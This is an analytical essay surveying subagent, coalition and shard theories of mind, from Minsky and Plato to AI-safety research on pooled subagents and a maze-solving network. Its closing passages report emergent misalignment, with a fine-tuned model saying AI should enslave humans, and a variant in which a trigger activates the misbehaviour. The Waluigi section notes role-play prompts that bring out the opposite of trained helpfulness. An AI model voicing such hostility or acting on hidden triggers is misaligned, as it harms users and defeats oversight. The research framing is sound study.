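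A B-brain handles a more general kind of mistake. It takes its inputs from another part of the brain, the A-brain, and has no connection to the outside world. It looks for signs that the A-brain is confused, repeating itself or stuck in unhelpful detail. It can do this without understanding the problem the A-brain is working on, just as a manager can notice that a meeting is going in circles without following the technical argument. A B-brain can therefore supervise with much less knowledge than Plato's reason has, but it might not notice if the A-brain were making steady progress toward something terrible.

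Minsky later expanded two levels into six. In one of his examples, Joan is crossing a street to deliver a report when she hears a car. She turns her head by instinct, recognises the sound through learning, and deliberates about whether to go back. At the other three levels, she considers how she chose, whether she chose well, and whether running across the road with an injured knee was worthy of her principles.

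### The self and self-control

These agents mostly can't understand one another. Minsky argues in the book that the simpler two agents are, the less likely it is that anything one does corresponds to something in the other, so there is little to translate. They can still use one another, which he calls exploitation. In *Exploitation*, Thirst can use Find and Get to reach a cup of water without containing any information about how they work. The same ignorance limits what people can say about themselves, and Minsky uses it in *Internal Communication* to explain why someone who can balance on a bicycle can't describe how.

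If no part understands the others, no part can be the self that most people think they have. Minsky writes "Self" with a capital letter for the myth that some special part contains the essence of the mind, and "self" for a person's ordinary individuality, which he accepts. He uses "single-agent fallacy" for the belief that decisions come from one centre of control. A single inner Self would explain nothing, since it has no parts that an explanation could use.

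Minsky also has to explain why people believe in a single self and why their behaviour is fairly consistent. To explain the belief, he points out that each person has one body, has private thoughts, and finds it hard to think two different things at once. To explain the consistency, he says in his 1977 paper, which Singh quotes, that coherence comes from many interacting agents, including some that compare what a person does with "self-images" formed earlier in life. In the 1986 book, these ideals come largely from parents and others to whom a child is attached. Their praise and blame change what the child wants, whereas ordinary success and failure change only the child's methods. Other agencies work over long periods and help give a person a stable character. In *The Self* (2005), a draft chapter of *The Emotion Machine*, Minsky adds that people need several models of themselves.

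On this view, self-control is one part of the mind using another, rather than a self controlling the rest. For example, when Minsky was getting sleepy while working on a problem, he imagined that a rival, whom he calls Professor Challenger, was about to solve it first. The thought made him angry enough to keep going. In *Emotion* he describes how an agency called Work used Anger to subdue Sleep. Work had no direct connection to Anger, but it could trigger the fantasy, which triggered Anger. Minsky thinks this is as rational as using a stick to reach for something.

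He also thinks it is fortunate that such methods are indirect, because a person whose Work agency could switch off Sleep might never rest. In *Emotional Exploitation*, from *The Emotion Machine*, he warns that too little anger lets the sleepiness return, while too much makes people forget what they were trying to do.

This resembles Plato's alliance between reason and spirit, in which anger also helps restrain a bodily desire. But Plato gives reason a right to command, while Minsky treats Work as just one agency among others. If Sleep had found a fantasy that got rid of Work, his theory would describe the result in the same way. Minsky is closer here to Nietzsche, who thought that one drive restrains another.

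### What researchers have built

Minsky admitted in the book's glossary that nobody had yet simulated the book's theories, partly because older computers were too small and slow and partly because he had not specified the theories clearly enough. Singh, who worked with him, complained in 2003 that the book presents its mechanisms in fragments and at different levels, so a programmer has to collect them from all over the text.

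Even the two basic terms seem to change meaning. In the book, "agency" means Builder seen from outside, as something that gets towers built, and "agent" means the simple process inside. Minsky (1991), in *Society of Mind*, a reply to four reviewers, seems to swap them. As Singh quotes him, an agent is a process seen from outside and an agency is the structure that produces its behaviour. Readers can usually tell which meaning he intends, but anyone writing a program based on the theory has to choose one.

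Minsky had already defended this way of working in the 1977 paper, where he expected some AI researchers to "cry out for more lower-level details". He replied that details would miss the point if machines that used them couldn't be made to think, and that the field was short of good ideas about how a mind is organised. This defence is fair for an early sketch but weaker for a theory several decades old, because a vague theory can fit almost any result.

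Researchers did build some of the pieces. Singh traces derivational analogy, a method Jaime Carbonell published in 1983, to K-lines. A program that uses it stores the whole search that led to a solution, including the dead ends, and replays it on a similar problem. Singh adds that nobody had produced a literal implementation of K-lines. Pattie Maes drew directly on the society of mind for a planning system made of many simple linked units. Robert Hearn used several of Minsky's devices for representing objects and events to control a simulated robot, and then wrote a programming language with K-lines as a basic element. Erik Mueller's ThoughtTreasure, a program for understanding children's stories, also drew directly on the society of mind. Singh's survey mentions no program that implements censors or B-brains.

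Researchers have taken Newell's own theory much further in practice, implementing his Soar program in a series of versions. Soar is meant to produce all thinking from a few basic mechanisms. One of these resembles noncompromise, because when Soar can't decide how to proceed, it treats the impasse as a new problem to solve. Singh replies on Minsky's behalf that no small set of mechanisms will suit every kind of thinking, so researchers should ask how to make several different designs work together. He also thinks Minsky's theory was ahead of its time, since few researchers in the 1980s and 1990s worked on learning, language, vision and action all at once.

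*Minsky Society of Mind at 40*, a post on a personal blog, argues less generously that the theory reflects the limits of the block-copying robot's computers, which were too slow to process its camera images in real time. This plausibly explains why Minsky favored using many methods, but his argument that intelligence must be explained in terms of unintelligent parts would hold on any computer.

Minsky's claim about diversity is more open to challenge. Singh expected researchers to eventually prove the book's "fundamental hypothesis" that intelligence comes from a vast variety of mechanisms rather than from a single principle. Since then, large neural networks trained with a few general methods have acquired many abilities for which Minsky would have written separate programs. A trained network may still contain a great variety of processes, so Minsky could be right about what a mind contains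 even if he was wrong about how to make one.

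## Subagents: a mind as a committee or coalition

A subagent is a part of an agent that a theorist also models as an agent, with preferences of its own. Most of Minsky's agents are too simple to want anything, so subagent models are closer to Plato's, in which spirit and appetite also want things. Subagent models therefore have to explain how parts that want different things settle on one course of action.

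### A committee with vetoes

Economists often describe what an agent wants with a utility function, a rule that gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes. One argument for this is that agents whose preferences go in circles can lose money and gain nothing. Suppose a woman prefers B to A, C to B and A to C, and will pay a penny for each swap. If she starts with A, she pays to swap it for B, then for C, then for A again, and ends up with what she started with, three pence poorer.

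John Wentworth's *Why Subagents?* (2019) describes an agent that has no utility function but can't be exploited in this way. The agent prefers any topping to plain cheese pizza, and prefers pepperoni and mushroom together to either alone. It won't trade pepperoni for mushroom or mushroom for pepperoni.

This agent won't trade mushroom for pepperoni or pepperoni for mushroom, so no set of numbers fits its preferences. If one topping had a higher number, the agent would give up the other to get it. If the numbers were equal, it would swap in either direction whenever the swap was free. Its preferences are incomplete, meaning they leave some pairs of options unranked without treating them as equally good. But because it refuses both trades, it never pays for a series of swaps that leaves it with the topping it started with.

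Wentworth points out that a committee of two would behave exactly this way if one member cared only about pepperoni, the other cared only about mushroom, and every change needed both members' agreement.

| Pizza | Pepperoni member's score | Mushroom member's score |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0 | 0 |
| Pepperoni | 1 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The committee accepts a change only if it lowers neither member's score. It accepts a move from plain to pepperoni, or from pepperoni to both toppings. But the pepperoni member vetoes a move from pepperoni to mushroom, and the mushroom member vetoes the reverse. The committee has no utility function, although each member has an ordinary one.

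The same method works for any finite set of options, as long as the preferences contain no cycles. Some preferences require a committee of more than two members, and mathematicians call the smallest sufficient number the order dimension. With infinitely many options, the committee may need infinitely many members.

The vetoes don't always determine what the committee chooses. If it has a plain pizza and someone offers it one of two toppings, no member vetoes either, so something else has to decide between them, such as habit or a coin toss. The model explains why an agent keeps what it has better than it explains how the agent got it.

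Wentworth uses incomplete preferences to model choices that depend on history. He imagines a traveller who prefers New York to Boston after arriving from Washington, but Boston to New York after arriving from Philadelphia. These preferences are consistent if "New York" is treated as two states, one for each route. The traveller can't change which route he took, so he has no preference between the two states, and a committee can represent the preferences he does have.

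Wentworth's main real example is a financial market. The order of past trades affects how much wealth each trader now has, which affects what the market as a whole will buy. The traders would never agree to redistribute their wealth, because someone would lose. Wentworth says that a market therefore has no utility function in general, though he doesn't prove this in the post.

People's choices also depend on their history. Wentworth suggests that human behaviour is roughly what a committee of negotiating subagents would produce, and he would bet that a complete brain scan would show several subagents rather than one. The pizza argument is only weak evidence for this, because a single agent with a strong dislike of giving things up could behave the same way as a committee. The argument also leaves out uncertainty, which Wentworth called a wide-open problem. He later retracted part of the argument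 because committee members can gain by making deals.

The veto committee is a political model, since its parts have goals and the outcome depends on how they relate to each other. Any member can block a decision, much as a single deputy could block a law in the old Polish parliament. But the committee has no ruler like Plato's reason, which considers what is good for the whole soul. Each member of the pizza committee considers only its own topping.

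### Indecision and therapy

Kaj Sotala, who writes about psychology and AI, uses subagents to explain akrasia, the failure to do what one thinks is best. In *Subagents, akrasia, and coherence in humans* (2019), he first notes that people often change their behaviour easily. If somebody points out that he could finish his chores faster in a different order, he says "oh" and changes the order. He therefore needs to explain why someone who knows they look at their phone too much keeps doing it.

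Sotala borrows a model from neuroscience in which many brain systems send bids for or against an action to the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain that help select movements. A strong bid suppresses its rivals. When someone is eating in a restaurant, the hunger system's bids suppress the threat system's. If a velociraptor comes through the window, the threat system's bid rises sharply, suppresses the hunger system's and makes the diner get up.

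The strength of a system's bid depends on how confident the system is that an action is best and how much weight the brain gives that system. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a planning system is 90 percent sure that a new habit would be better and has a weight of 2, while a system that guards against danger is only 40 percent sure that the new habit is harmful but has a weight of 5. Multiplying confidence by weight gives a bid of 1.8 for the new habit and 2.0 against it, so the person keeps the old habit even though the planning system is far more confident.

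Sotala calls systems of the second kind protectors. His example is Eric, a boy who learns at home that it is unsafe to disagree with people, and so develops a protector that makes him say yes to everything. As an adult he has no time left for himself, and he develops a second protector that keeps him away from people who might ask him for things. When this isn't enough, a third makes him exhausted and depressed, which gives him an acceptable excuse. Each later protector solves a problem that the previous one caused or left unsolved. Each made sense when it formed, but together they leave Eric much worse off than a planner who could see the whole problem at once would have.

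On this account, akrasia is disagreement among subagents. Some of the subsystems of the person on the phone are convinced that he should stop, and others are not. The account risks explaining any failure, since one can always suppose that there was a strong bid that nobody noticed. But Sotala does make some more specific predictions. Habits should be hardest to change when the benefits of changing are remote or come from a source the person has less reason to trust, as when someone has read that a food is unhealthy but has enjoyed it every time. Habits should also be harder to change under stress. These predictions are testable, but many of them would also follow from a single system that discounts distant and uncertain rewards.

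Sotala's protectors have less power to block a decision than Wentworth's committee members, because a protector can lose if enough other subagents bid against it. A commenter on *Why Subagents?* suggests how the two models fit together. If some subagents are strong enough to block a particular decision, and the others are too weak to matter or don't care about it, the result looks like a committee that has to be unanimous.

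Sotala also quotes Minsky's story of Professor Challenger at length, which documents a link between Minsky and at least one subagent model. But the story is an interlude, and Sotala draws most of his argument from neuroscience and Internal Family Systems, a form of psychotherapy.

Richard Schwartz, who developed Internal Family Systems therapy, taught that people have three kinds of troubled parts. Exiles hold painful memories, managers try to prevent reminders of them, and firefighters distract the person when a reminder gets through. A man whose exile holds the memory of an early rejection might have a manager that stops him from asking anyone out and a firefighter that makes him drink after a bad date. The therapist helps the client talk to these parts as if they were people.

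Sotala at first thought this was nonsense. In *Building up to an Internal Family Systems model* he tries to make it plausible by designing a robot that has to learn without destroying itself. The robot stores a memory of every situation that led to serious damage, and a fear model learns to recognise similar situations. Managers then learn to block actions that would trigger the fear model, and if it is triggered anyway, firefighters get the robot away. A planner also looks for the most rewarding action, but it has few votes.

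These subagents compete for a workspace that holds one item at a time. At each step, the robot picks an item at random, with a probability proportional to its votes, and an intention becomes an action only if it stays in the workspace for several steps. A moderate loss of votes therefore makes action much less likely. Suppose the intention to make breakfast has to win three draws in a row. With three quarters of the votes, it succeeds on about 42 percent of attempts (0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75). With one quarter, it still enters the workspace regularly but succeeds on under 2 percent of attempts.

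The subagents can also form alliances, although they can't see each other directly. A manager that wants to keep the robot from touching the stove may learn to vote for the planner's proposal to cook dinner, because this keeps a curious subagent's proposal to poke the stove out of the workspace. The design also fails in some familiar ways. A manager learns to prevent fear rather than danger, so it may stop the robot from even thinking about a problem. A separate subagent that narrates the robot's actions sees only the results, and may conclude that the robot is forgetful.

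If human minds work anything like this, Sotala thinks, talking to a part might help by bringing an old memory into the workspace, where the rest of the mind can judge whether the danger still exists. Talking to a trusted friend would do something similar. The therapy also claims that beneath the parts everyone has a calm and compassionate "Self" that ought to lead them. Sotala interprets this Self as a state in which no subagent has an outsized share of the votes. Schwartz's Self is rather like Plato's reason, a natural leader whom the other parts can learn to trust. On Sotala's reading, there is no leader, and the mind is calm when no subagent is signaling an emergency.

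The robot shows only that such an architecture is possible, as Sotala intended. His evidence that people have it comes mostly from his own experience and that of people he knows, and he warns that there was "conspicuously little peer-reviewed evidence" for the therapy when he wrote. His own parts feel to him more like bodily sensations than people. In a short definition of "subagent" elsewhere, he allows that subagents need not be very active, and that the "parts" of a conflicted person may be different sets of beliefs that one system consults in turn. On that reading the model is no longer political, because sets of beliefs that are only consulted have no goals of their own.

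### Agents made of agents

Wentworth and Sotala both describe a single level of parts inside one agent. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, wants a theory that covers any number of levels. A person may contain many drives, people make up companies, and companies make up economies. He set out the idea in an edited conversation with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, after several attempts at an ordinary introduction stalled.

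Following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, Kulveit counts a group as an agent if treating it as having beliefs and goals helps to predict what it does. He is interested in cases where both the whole and its parts pass this test, and he thinks AI safety lacks good mathematics for them. He wants mathematics that represents a whole and its parts as the same kind of object, so that a company need not be modeled as a contract while its employees are modeled as agents. It would also let levels hold different beliefs and have goals about each other, as when a company wants its employees to be more loyal.

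Kulveit compares the situation to the time before game theory. Generals, gamblers and chess players all knew things about conflict and cooperation, but few people suspected that one piece of mathematics could cover all of them. He hopes for a similar result here, one that could express what it means for a whole to be kind to its parts. Some people seem to him to run an "internal dictatorship" that suppresses many of their motives. He tries instead to get his own desires to trust the whole, though Plato would have asked which of those desires deserved to be trusted.

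One commenter on Kulveit's post thinks that multiple agents are a poor model of a single human mind, and that the idea is far more popular with computer scientists than with neuroscientists. Another, drawing on physics, warns that large systems often follow different rules from the smaller ones that make them up. Kulveit has not yet answered either objection with a formalism, and the comparison with game theory is only a hope until someone finds one.

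Richard Ngo, an independent AI researcher, has a similar project but prefers the word "coalitional" to Kulveit's "hierarchical". In a comment on Kulveit's post, he explains that a theory with three layers doing three different jobs would be hierarchical, but its rules would change from layer to layer. Coalitions usually divide into smaller coalitions. By this standard, Plato's model is only partly coalitional. He gives the city and the soul the same three-part structure but doesn't divide appetite into a smaller reason, spirit and appetite.

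In 2025 Ngo proposed that an intelligent agent is a coalition of cooperating subagents, and he suggested institutions that could hold it together. Subagents could combine their forecasts in a prediction market, where those who forecast badly lose money and influence. They could use auctions to decide which of them controls an action, and votes to decide what the whole should value. All three are ways to get self-interested members to reveal what they know or want, a problem the veto committee doesn't address.

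The division has to stop somewhere, or every agent would contain infinitely many others. Ngo thinks it stops at subagents with very simple jobs. One such subagent, whose planning would hardly differ from a reflex, might exist only to pick up a cup in the next second. It would score 1 for success, 0 for failure and −10 for knocking the cup over.

Some agents don't look like coalitions. A simple chess program searches through possible moves, scores the resulting positions by a fixed rule, and plays well without any subagents. Ngo answers that a program can do without them in chess because it can calculate far enough ahead. In the wider world, he argues, a planning subagent may propose a clever scheme that another subagent has good reason to distrust even though it can't find a specific flaw, and an agent that can take both views into account will be more robust. This is a plausible reason to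 think coalitions are useful, but it doesn't show that they are necessary, because a single system could also learn to distrust clever schemes. Ngo accepts that coalitional agency needs much more mathematics before it is a real theory.

### Pooling probabilities

*Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (Lee, Kondor and Ngo, 2026) supplies some of that mathematics. It represents an agent by a probability distribution, a list of possible outcomes with probabilities that sum to 1. The idea comes from active inference, a neuroscience theory in which an agent predicts the outcomes it is trying to bring about. An agent that likes cats would give a high probability to stroking one. For a language model, the outcomes are the possible next words.

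The whole agent's distribution comes from combining those of its subagents, and there are two standard ways to do this. Linear pooling takes a weighted average. Logarithmic pooling multiplies the probabilities together, each raised to the power of its subagent's weight, and rescales the results to sum to 1:

P(o) = P₁(o)^β₁ × P₂(o)^β₂ × … × Pₙ(o)^βₙ / Z

Here o is an outcome, Pᵢ is the distribution of subagent i, the weights βᵢ sum to 1, and Z is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to 1.

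Suppose two subagents with equal weights are choosing how to spend an evening. Both give a probability of 90 percent to staying at home. The first gives 9 percent to a concert and 1 percent to the gym, and the second gives 1 percent to the concert and 9 percent to the gym. Linear pooling gives 90 percent to home and 5 percent to each outing. Logarithmic pooling gives about 94 percent to home and 3 percent to each outing, because it gives more effect to each subagent's low probability for the other's favourite outing.

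If a subagent gave an outcome zero probability, the logarithmic pool would too, whatever the other subagents wanted. That subagent would have a veto, like each member of Wentworth's committee. But Lee and colleagues assume in their main results that every subagent gives every outcome some probability, so a subagent can make an outcome very unlikely but can't rule it out.

There is a good reason to choose logarithmic pooling. Most neural networks that choose among options end by giving each option a score, then convert the scores into probabilities so that adding scores multiplies probabilities. If several components each add to the final scores, their contributions therefore combine by multiplication.

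Lee and colleagues measure how well a subagent is doing by the logarithm of the probability it gave to whatever happens. This score is 0 if the probability was 1, and more negative the lower the probability. A subagent gains from joining a pool if its average score is higher when the pool chooses the outcomes than when it chooses them alone. In the evening example, each subagent averages about −0.36 alone. Both gain from the logarithmic pool, where they average about −0.32, and lose from the linear one, where they average about −0.45.

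The framework uses this score because training a language model raises the log probability it gives to the text it sees. But that text was written by other people, so a network does best by matching how often each word occurs. In this framework the outcomes come from the pool, and a subagent does best if the pool always produces the outcome that the subagent finds most likely. The subagent that gives the concert 9 percent would therefore score higher if it never went to another concert. This is a strange way to describe a desire for music, and the results about who gains all depend on it.

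### Who gains from joining

Lee and colleagues prove that two subagents with different distributions can't both gain when there are only two outcomes. Suppose the outcomes are working and resting, and one subagent gives working a probability of 80 percent and the other 60 percent. With equal weights, the logarithmic pool gives working about 71 percent. Both subagents favour working, so the second gains and the first loses. If the second had given working only 30 percent, the pool would have given it about 57 percent, and both would have lost.

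The proof depends on the fact that the pool always falls between the two subagents. If x is the pool's probability of working and xᵢ is subagent i's, the subagent's score changes by

(x − xᵢ) × log(xᵢ / (1 − xᵢ))

The second factor is positive for a subagent that favours working and negative for one that favours resting. If both favour working, the keener one loses, because the pool is less keen than that subagent. If they favour different outcomes, each gets less of what it favours. A neutral subagent neither gains nor loses, but the other loses.

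With three or more outcomes, all the subagents can gain, as the evening example shows. Lee and colleagues use the same method to prove this for any number of subagents. In their proof, the subagents agree on a default outcome, and each has a mild private preference that the others strongly reject. Pooling makes the default more likely, and all of them score better. This harmony is rather narrow, because it comes from subagents that already agree about nearly everything and cancel out each other's private preferences. Lee and colleagues also prove that for some sets of subagents, no choice of weights lets all of them gain.

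Under linear pooling, no subagent can gain without another losing, however many outcomes there are. An average of different distributions is more spread out than its members are on average, and a subagent scores worse when outcomes are spread over things it thinks unlikely. When Lee and colleagues add up the gains and losses according to the subagents' weights, the total is always negative unless the distributions are identical, so at least one subagent loses.

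Lee and colleagues compare linear pooling to a random dictatorship, because it gives the same result as picking one subagent by lot to decide alone. Plato's democratic man also lets his desires rule in turn, as if by lot. The theorem makes one complaint against him precise, since desires that rule like this can't all do better than they would alone. But it doesn't support Plato's main complaint, that the man chooses badly for himself as a whole.

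A subagent may itself be a pool of smaller subagents, and Lee and colleagues prove that they don't necessarily benefit when it does. For example, the subagent that gave working 60 percent gained when the pool raised this to 71. It could itself be an equal pool of an ambitious subagent that gives working 90 percent and a tired one that gives it 20 percent, since their logarithmic pool is exactly 60 percent. The tired subagent alone would give resting 80 percent. Resting gets 40 percent in the smaller pool and only 29 percent in the larger one, so joining the larger pool leaves the tired subagent worse off.

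This is a problem for anyone who hopes, like Kulveit, for a theory in which wholes are kind to their parts at every level. A coalition might treat all its direct members well and still be bad for those members' own members, and it couldn't tell without looking inside its direct members.

### Strengthening one persona and its opposite

The paper applies its account to language models that play characters. Some users have reported that after developers train a model to be helpful, it can become easier to get the opposite behavior from it, for instance by asking it to play a role. This is called the "Waluigi effect", after the rival of Luigi, a friendly character in Nintendo's games. Lee and colleagues use "Luigi" for a benevolent component of the model's distribution and "Waluigi" for an opposing one.

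They ask what happens if Luigi's weight goes up while the model's total behaviour stays almost the same. In a simplified example with invented numbers, Luigi pushes towards friendliness with a strength of 1, Waluigi pushes against it with a strength of 1, and a neutral component does neither. Their weights are 0.2, 0.1 and 0.7, so the total push towards friendliness is 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1. If Luigi's weight rises to 0.3 but the model becomes no friendlier, Waluigi's weight must rise to 0.2 and the neutral component's must fall to 0.5.

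The result depends mainly on the condition that total behaviour stays nearly fixed. If the total in this example could rise to 0.2, Waluigi could stay at 0.1. Waluigi must grow only when the permitted change in behaviour is smaller than Luigi's extra push. The theorem also assumes that no other friendly component loses weight, since such a loss could offset Luigi's growth without any hostile component growing. Finally, it assumes that only the weights change, whereas real training can change the components themselves.

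Lee and colleagues defend the condition by pointing out that developers often penalise a model for moving too far from its earlier behaviour during further training. They also prove that if all of an agent's subagents gain from being in it, any agent close enough to it also divides into subagents that all gain. But this shows only that a small change can preserve the arrangement. Developers who train a model to be more helpful normally want its behaviour to change, and the theorem doesn't establish that the change must be small enough for Waluigi to grow.

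They also conclude that developers could reduce bad behaviour more by deliberately bringing out the hostile persona and then suppressing it than by strengthening the friendly one alone. The proof compares the two methods when each may change the model by the same small amount. It relies on approximations that hold only for small changes, so it doesn't establish that the first method would work over a full course of training, or that bringing out a hostile persona would be safe.

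Lee and colleagues also call the Waluigi analysis a "theoretical baseline" and caution that names like Luigi are labels for components of a probability distribution, which may not match any circuit in a real model or any character a person could recognise. Their own mathematics supports this caution, because they prove that any distribution of the kind they study can be split into different subagents in many ways. Their subagents also don't negotiate. A formula combines them, and a subagent that loses out can't object, leave or look for allies, so the coalition is much less political than the quarrelling household that Plato put inside the young timocrat.

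## Shards: values as learned, context-dependent influences

Shard theory tries to explain how desires form, whereas subagent models start with parts that already have them. Quintin Pope, then a PhD student at Oregon State University, and Alex Turner, then a postdoctoral researcher at Berkeley, published the theory in 2022. They count anything that influences a person's decisions in some contexts as a value, even a weakness for doughnuts. Because calling that a value sounds odd, they call it a doughnut shard. A shard is a learned influence on decisions that becomes active in contexts like those in which reward strengthened it.

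Pope studies how people acquire values because he wants AI systems to acquire them in the same way. In a 2023 interview with AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, he compared the task to copying a painting. A camera records colours and shapes more exactly than a second painter could, but it misses the texture of the brushwork and the smell of the paint. A painter who repeats the original process may reproduce qualities that nobody thought to specify. Pope thinks human values have many such qualities, so he would rather copy the process that produces those values than work from a list of them.

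### A baby and a pouch of juice

Pope and Turner assume that the fine wiring of the cortex, the brain's outer layer, is mostly random at birth. The brain then learns by constantly predicting what it will sense next and correcting its errors, and by strengthening whatever led to reward. Simple inborn circuits deliver the reward.

Suppose one of these circuits responds when a hungry baby tastes sugar. The baby happens to sip from a pouch of apple juice. The reward strengthens the computations that led to the sip, so she becomes more likely to reach for a pouch the next time she sees one. At this stage she has only a reflex. Her arm moves towards a pouch in the middle of her view, but she does nothing if the pouch is behind her.

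Credit assignment is the problem of deciding which computations to strengthen. The sugar circuit can't recognise a pouch, so it needs a crude rule, such as strengthening whatever was active in the last thirty seconds but inactive just before then. This rule also strengthens irrelevant activity, like a kick shortly before the sip, but repetition corrects most of these mistakes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a computation gains a point when it precedes a reward and loses one when it precedes a disappointment. After twenty sips, the reach has 20 points because it preceded all of them, while the kick has −1 because it preceded four sips and five disappointments.

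Meanwhile, the baby is building a model of the room by making predictions. One day she happens to turn round and sees a juice pouch behind her. The old reflex fires, and she gets her sip. The reward strengthens the turn as well as the reach, and it links the turn to the part of her model that represents juice behind her. Later she learns to make simple plans in the same way, such as moving when she predicts that this will bring a pouch into view. The reflex has become a set of connected influences that lead her to juice from many starting points. Pope and Turner call this set a juice shard.

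On this account, the baby comes to want juice rather than reward. The reward strengthened the computations that led to her sips, which were about pouches and where they were, and none of them represented the sugar circuit in her brain. Pope and Turner use this to explain why most people wouldn't want a wire in the brain that stimulated their reward circuits directly. An adult with a juice shard can predict that she would drink less juice with the wire in, so the shard makes her less inclined to get it. Similarly, a person would refuse a pill that made murder seem slightly more acceptable, because they would judge the future with the pill by their current values.

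This argument depends on the order in which a system learns things. The baby learns about juice years before she hears of reward circuits. An AI system that already understood how its developers scored it might be thinking about the score when a reward arrived, and the same rule would then strengthen that thought. Pope and Turner acknowledge that some people come to value pleasure for its own sake.

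### Several influences on one plan

A baby soon develops other shards. If a friendly adult is in the room, a social shard may favour crawling to the adult while the juice shard favours crawling to the pouch. If she keeps turning back and forth, she reaches neither, so she learns to settle on one plan. Pope and Turner describe the shards as bidding for and against plans, but they give no formula for adding up the bids.

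A simple version would add up the shards' scores for each plan. Suppose the juice shard gives 5 points to crawling to the pouch, and the social shard gives 4 to crawling to the adult. For a third plan, taking the pouch to the adult, the juice shard gives 4 and the social shard gives 3. The third plan wins with 7 points, although neither shard scores it highest. Now suppose the pouch is out of sight, which leaves both shards unchanged but cuts the juice shard's contribution to a fifth. The third plan now gets only 3.8 points, less than the 4 for crawling to the adult, so the baby leaves the juice and crawls to the adult.

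In the AXRP interview, Pope says that a person's values also affect which plans come to mind, before the person compares them. Someone who is asked how to get a man's mother out of a burning building will think of firefighters carrying her out. They probably won't think of an explosion that throws her body clear, though this would also get her out.

Pope and Turner use context to explain several puzzles about adult behaviour. Most people would ruin an expensive pair of shoes to save a child drowning in front of them, but few give the same sum to save a child far away. Pope and Turner suggest that people's past rewards for helping children, such as a smile, mostly came face to face, so the sight of a child activates the relevant shard much more strongly than a statistic does. They also explain why a shopper avoids the sweets aisle. A shopper with fixed preferences would have no reason to avoid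 it, since they could walk down it and either buy sweets or not. But if seeing sweets strengthens the desire for them, it makes sense for the shopper's other shards to steer the shopper away before that desire grows too strong.

These explanations are plausible, but Pope and Turner knew the facts before they explained them. They also admit to gaps, such as having no satisfying account of why short-term and long-term offers of money should activate different shards.

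### How a shard differs from a subagent

Pope and Turner argue that shards are not generally full subagents. Each member of Wentworth's pizza committee can compare any two pizzas, whereas a shard only has to push for or against certain options when something activates it. The simplest shards are little more than reflexes. Pope and Turner estimate that most shards pursue goals only in the sense that a bacterium or a thermostat does.

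Shards also share a single model of the world. If the adult in the baby's room moves to another chair, the baby updates her picture of the room once, and both the juice shard and the social shard can use the new picture. A full subagent might have its own beliefs about where the adult is, as well as its own preferences.

A shard may not have a consistent aim. Pope and Turner describe a family shard as a collection of smaller influences, grouped together because they grew out of similar rewards. One might favour futures in which the family is happy, and another might favour making one's mother proud. These can conflict, as when a son stays in a career that impresses his mother but leaves him no time to visit her.

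Some shard theorists go further and describe the largest shards as negotiating with each other, which makes them similar to the members of Ngo's coalitions. In one of their examples, a student's other values lead her to turn down a prestigious law school because she fears that success there would strengthen her selfish streak. Turner has guessed that even the most advanced shards would have no private model of the world. But people recall bad events more easily when they are upset, so different shards may at least draw on different memories. If they do, the difference between a shard and a subagent is one of degree.

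Shard theory is therefore a borderline case of a political model of mind. It divides the mind into many parts, and a person's conduct depends on how they combine, but only the more complex shards clearly have ends of their own. Plato's spirit loves honour even when reason is in charge, whereas a doughnut shard may have almost no effect on someone who isn't near a doughnut or thinking about one.

### Cheese and the corner of the maze

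Turner later supervised an experiment on a neural network with about 3.5 million weights, which is tiny by current standards. Lauro Langosco and colleagues had trained it to steer a virtual mouse through mazes to a piece of cheese, rewarding it when the mouse reached the cheese. During training, the cheese was always in the five-by-five block of squares at the top right. In new mazes with the cheese elsewhere, the network sometimes steered the mouse to the cheese and sometimes towards the top-right corner.

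Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied what determined whether the mouse went to the cheese or the corner. They ran the network in about 5,000 mazes with a fork where one path led to the cheese and the other to the corner. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4 percent of them, so always guessing "cheese" would be right that often. A statistical model was right 82.4 percent of the time, making over a third fewer errors than that guess. It used only the distance from the cheese to the corner, the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese, and the number of steps from the fork to the cheese.

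The straight-line distance helped predict the choice even after Mini and colleagues accounted for the number of steps. This is odd for a system that only weighs the effort of reaching a goal, because the mouse can't walk through walls. It makes more sense if cheese that looks close activates its pursuit, much as the sight of a pouch activates the baby's reach.

Mini and colleagues then examined the network's activations, which about halfway through form 128 grids, or channels, of 16 by 16 numbers. In 11 of these channels, high values marked the position of the cheese. To test whether these channels affected the mouse's path, the researchers replaced the values in them with values from another maze. When the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, the network's preferred move at the fork changed in 40 percent of 200 mazes. When the cheese was in the same place, the move changed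 in 11 percent. The channels therefore affect the choice mainly, but not only, by marking where the cheese is.

When the researchers set just one of the 32,768 activations to +5.5, at a point in the grid corresponding to another part of the maze, the mouse often went there and ignored the real cheese. It was harder to steer the mouse to places far from its usual route to the corner.

To measure how well such edits worked, they took the geometric mean of the probabilities of the correct moves along the path to the target. In 13-by-13 mazes, this averaged 0.647 with one channel edited and 0.695 with all eleven. The difference compounds with each move. Over ten moves, 0.647 gives about a 1.3 percent chance of going straight to the target, and 0.695 gives about 2.6 percent. Moving the cheese itself worked better than either edit, so the network must also track the cheese in ways the researchers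 hadn't found.

The researchers could also weaken one goal without affecting the other. They recorded the network's activations in the same maze with and without cheese, and called the difference a cheese vector. Subtracting this vector from the activations made the mouse much less likely to head for the cheese, but adding it had no effect. Adding a vector for the top-right corner drew the mouse there, but subtracting it didn't keep the mouse away. Adding the corner vector while subtracting the cheese vector produced both effects.

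A single reward had therefore produced at least two goals. Their strength depended on the maze, and researchers could alter them separately. That fits shard theory well, but the network had only one small task, and the experiment doesn't show whether the influences in a more capable system could plan or make alliances.

### Personas in language models

Later experiments on language models bear on how far a trained value spreads. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote insecure code without warning the user. When asked a set of questions unrelated to code, the model then gave harmful or hostile answers, such as that AI should enslave humans, about 20 percent of the time. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment because the training examples contained no such answers.

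This result seems to be a problem for shard theory, because a shard that formed in one narrow training context should have stayed mostly dormant elsewhere. Two variations of the experiment make the result easier to explain. In one, the training examples contained the same insecure code, but the users asked for it for a computer security class, and the model didn't become hostile. In the other, the assistant wrote insecure code only when the prompt contained a trigger, and the model later misbehaved only when the trigger was present.

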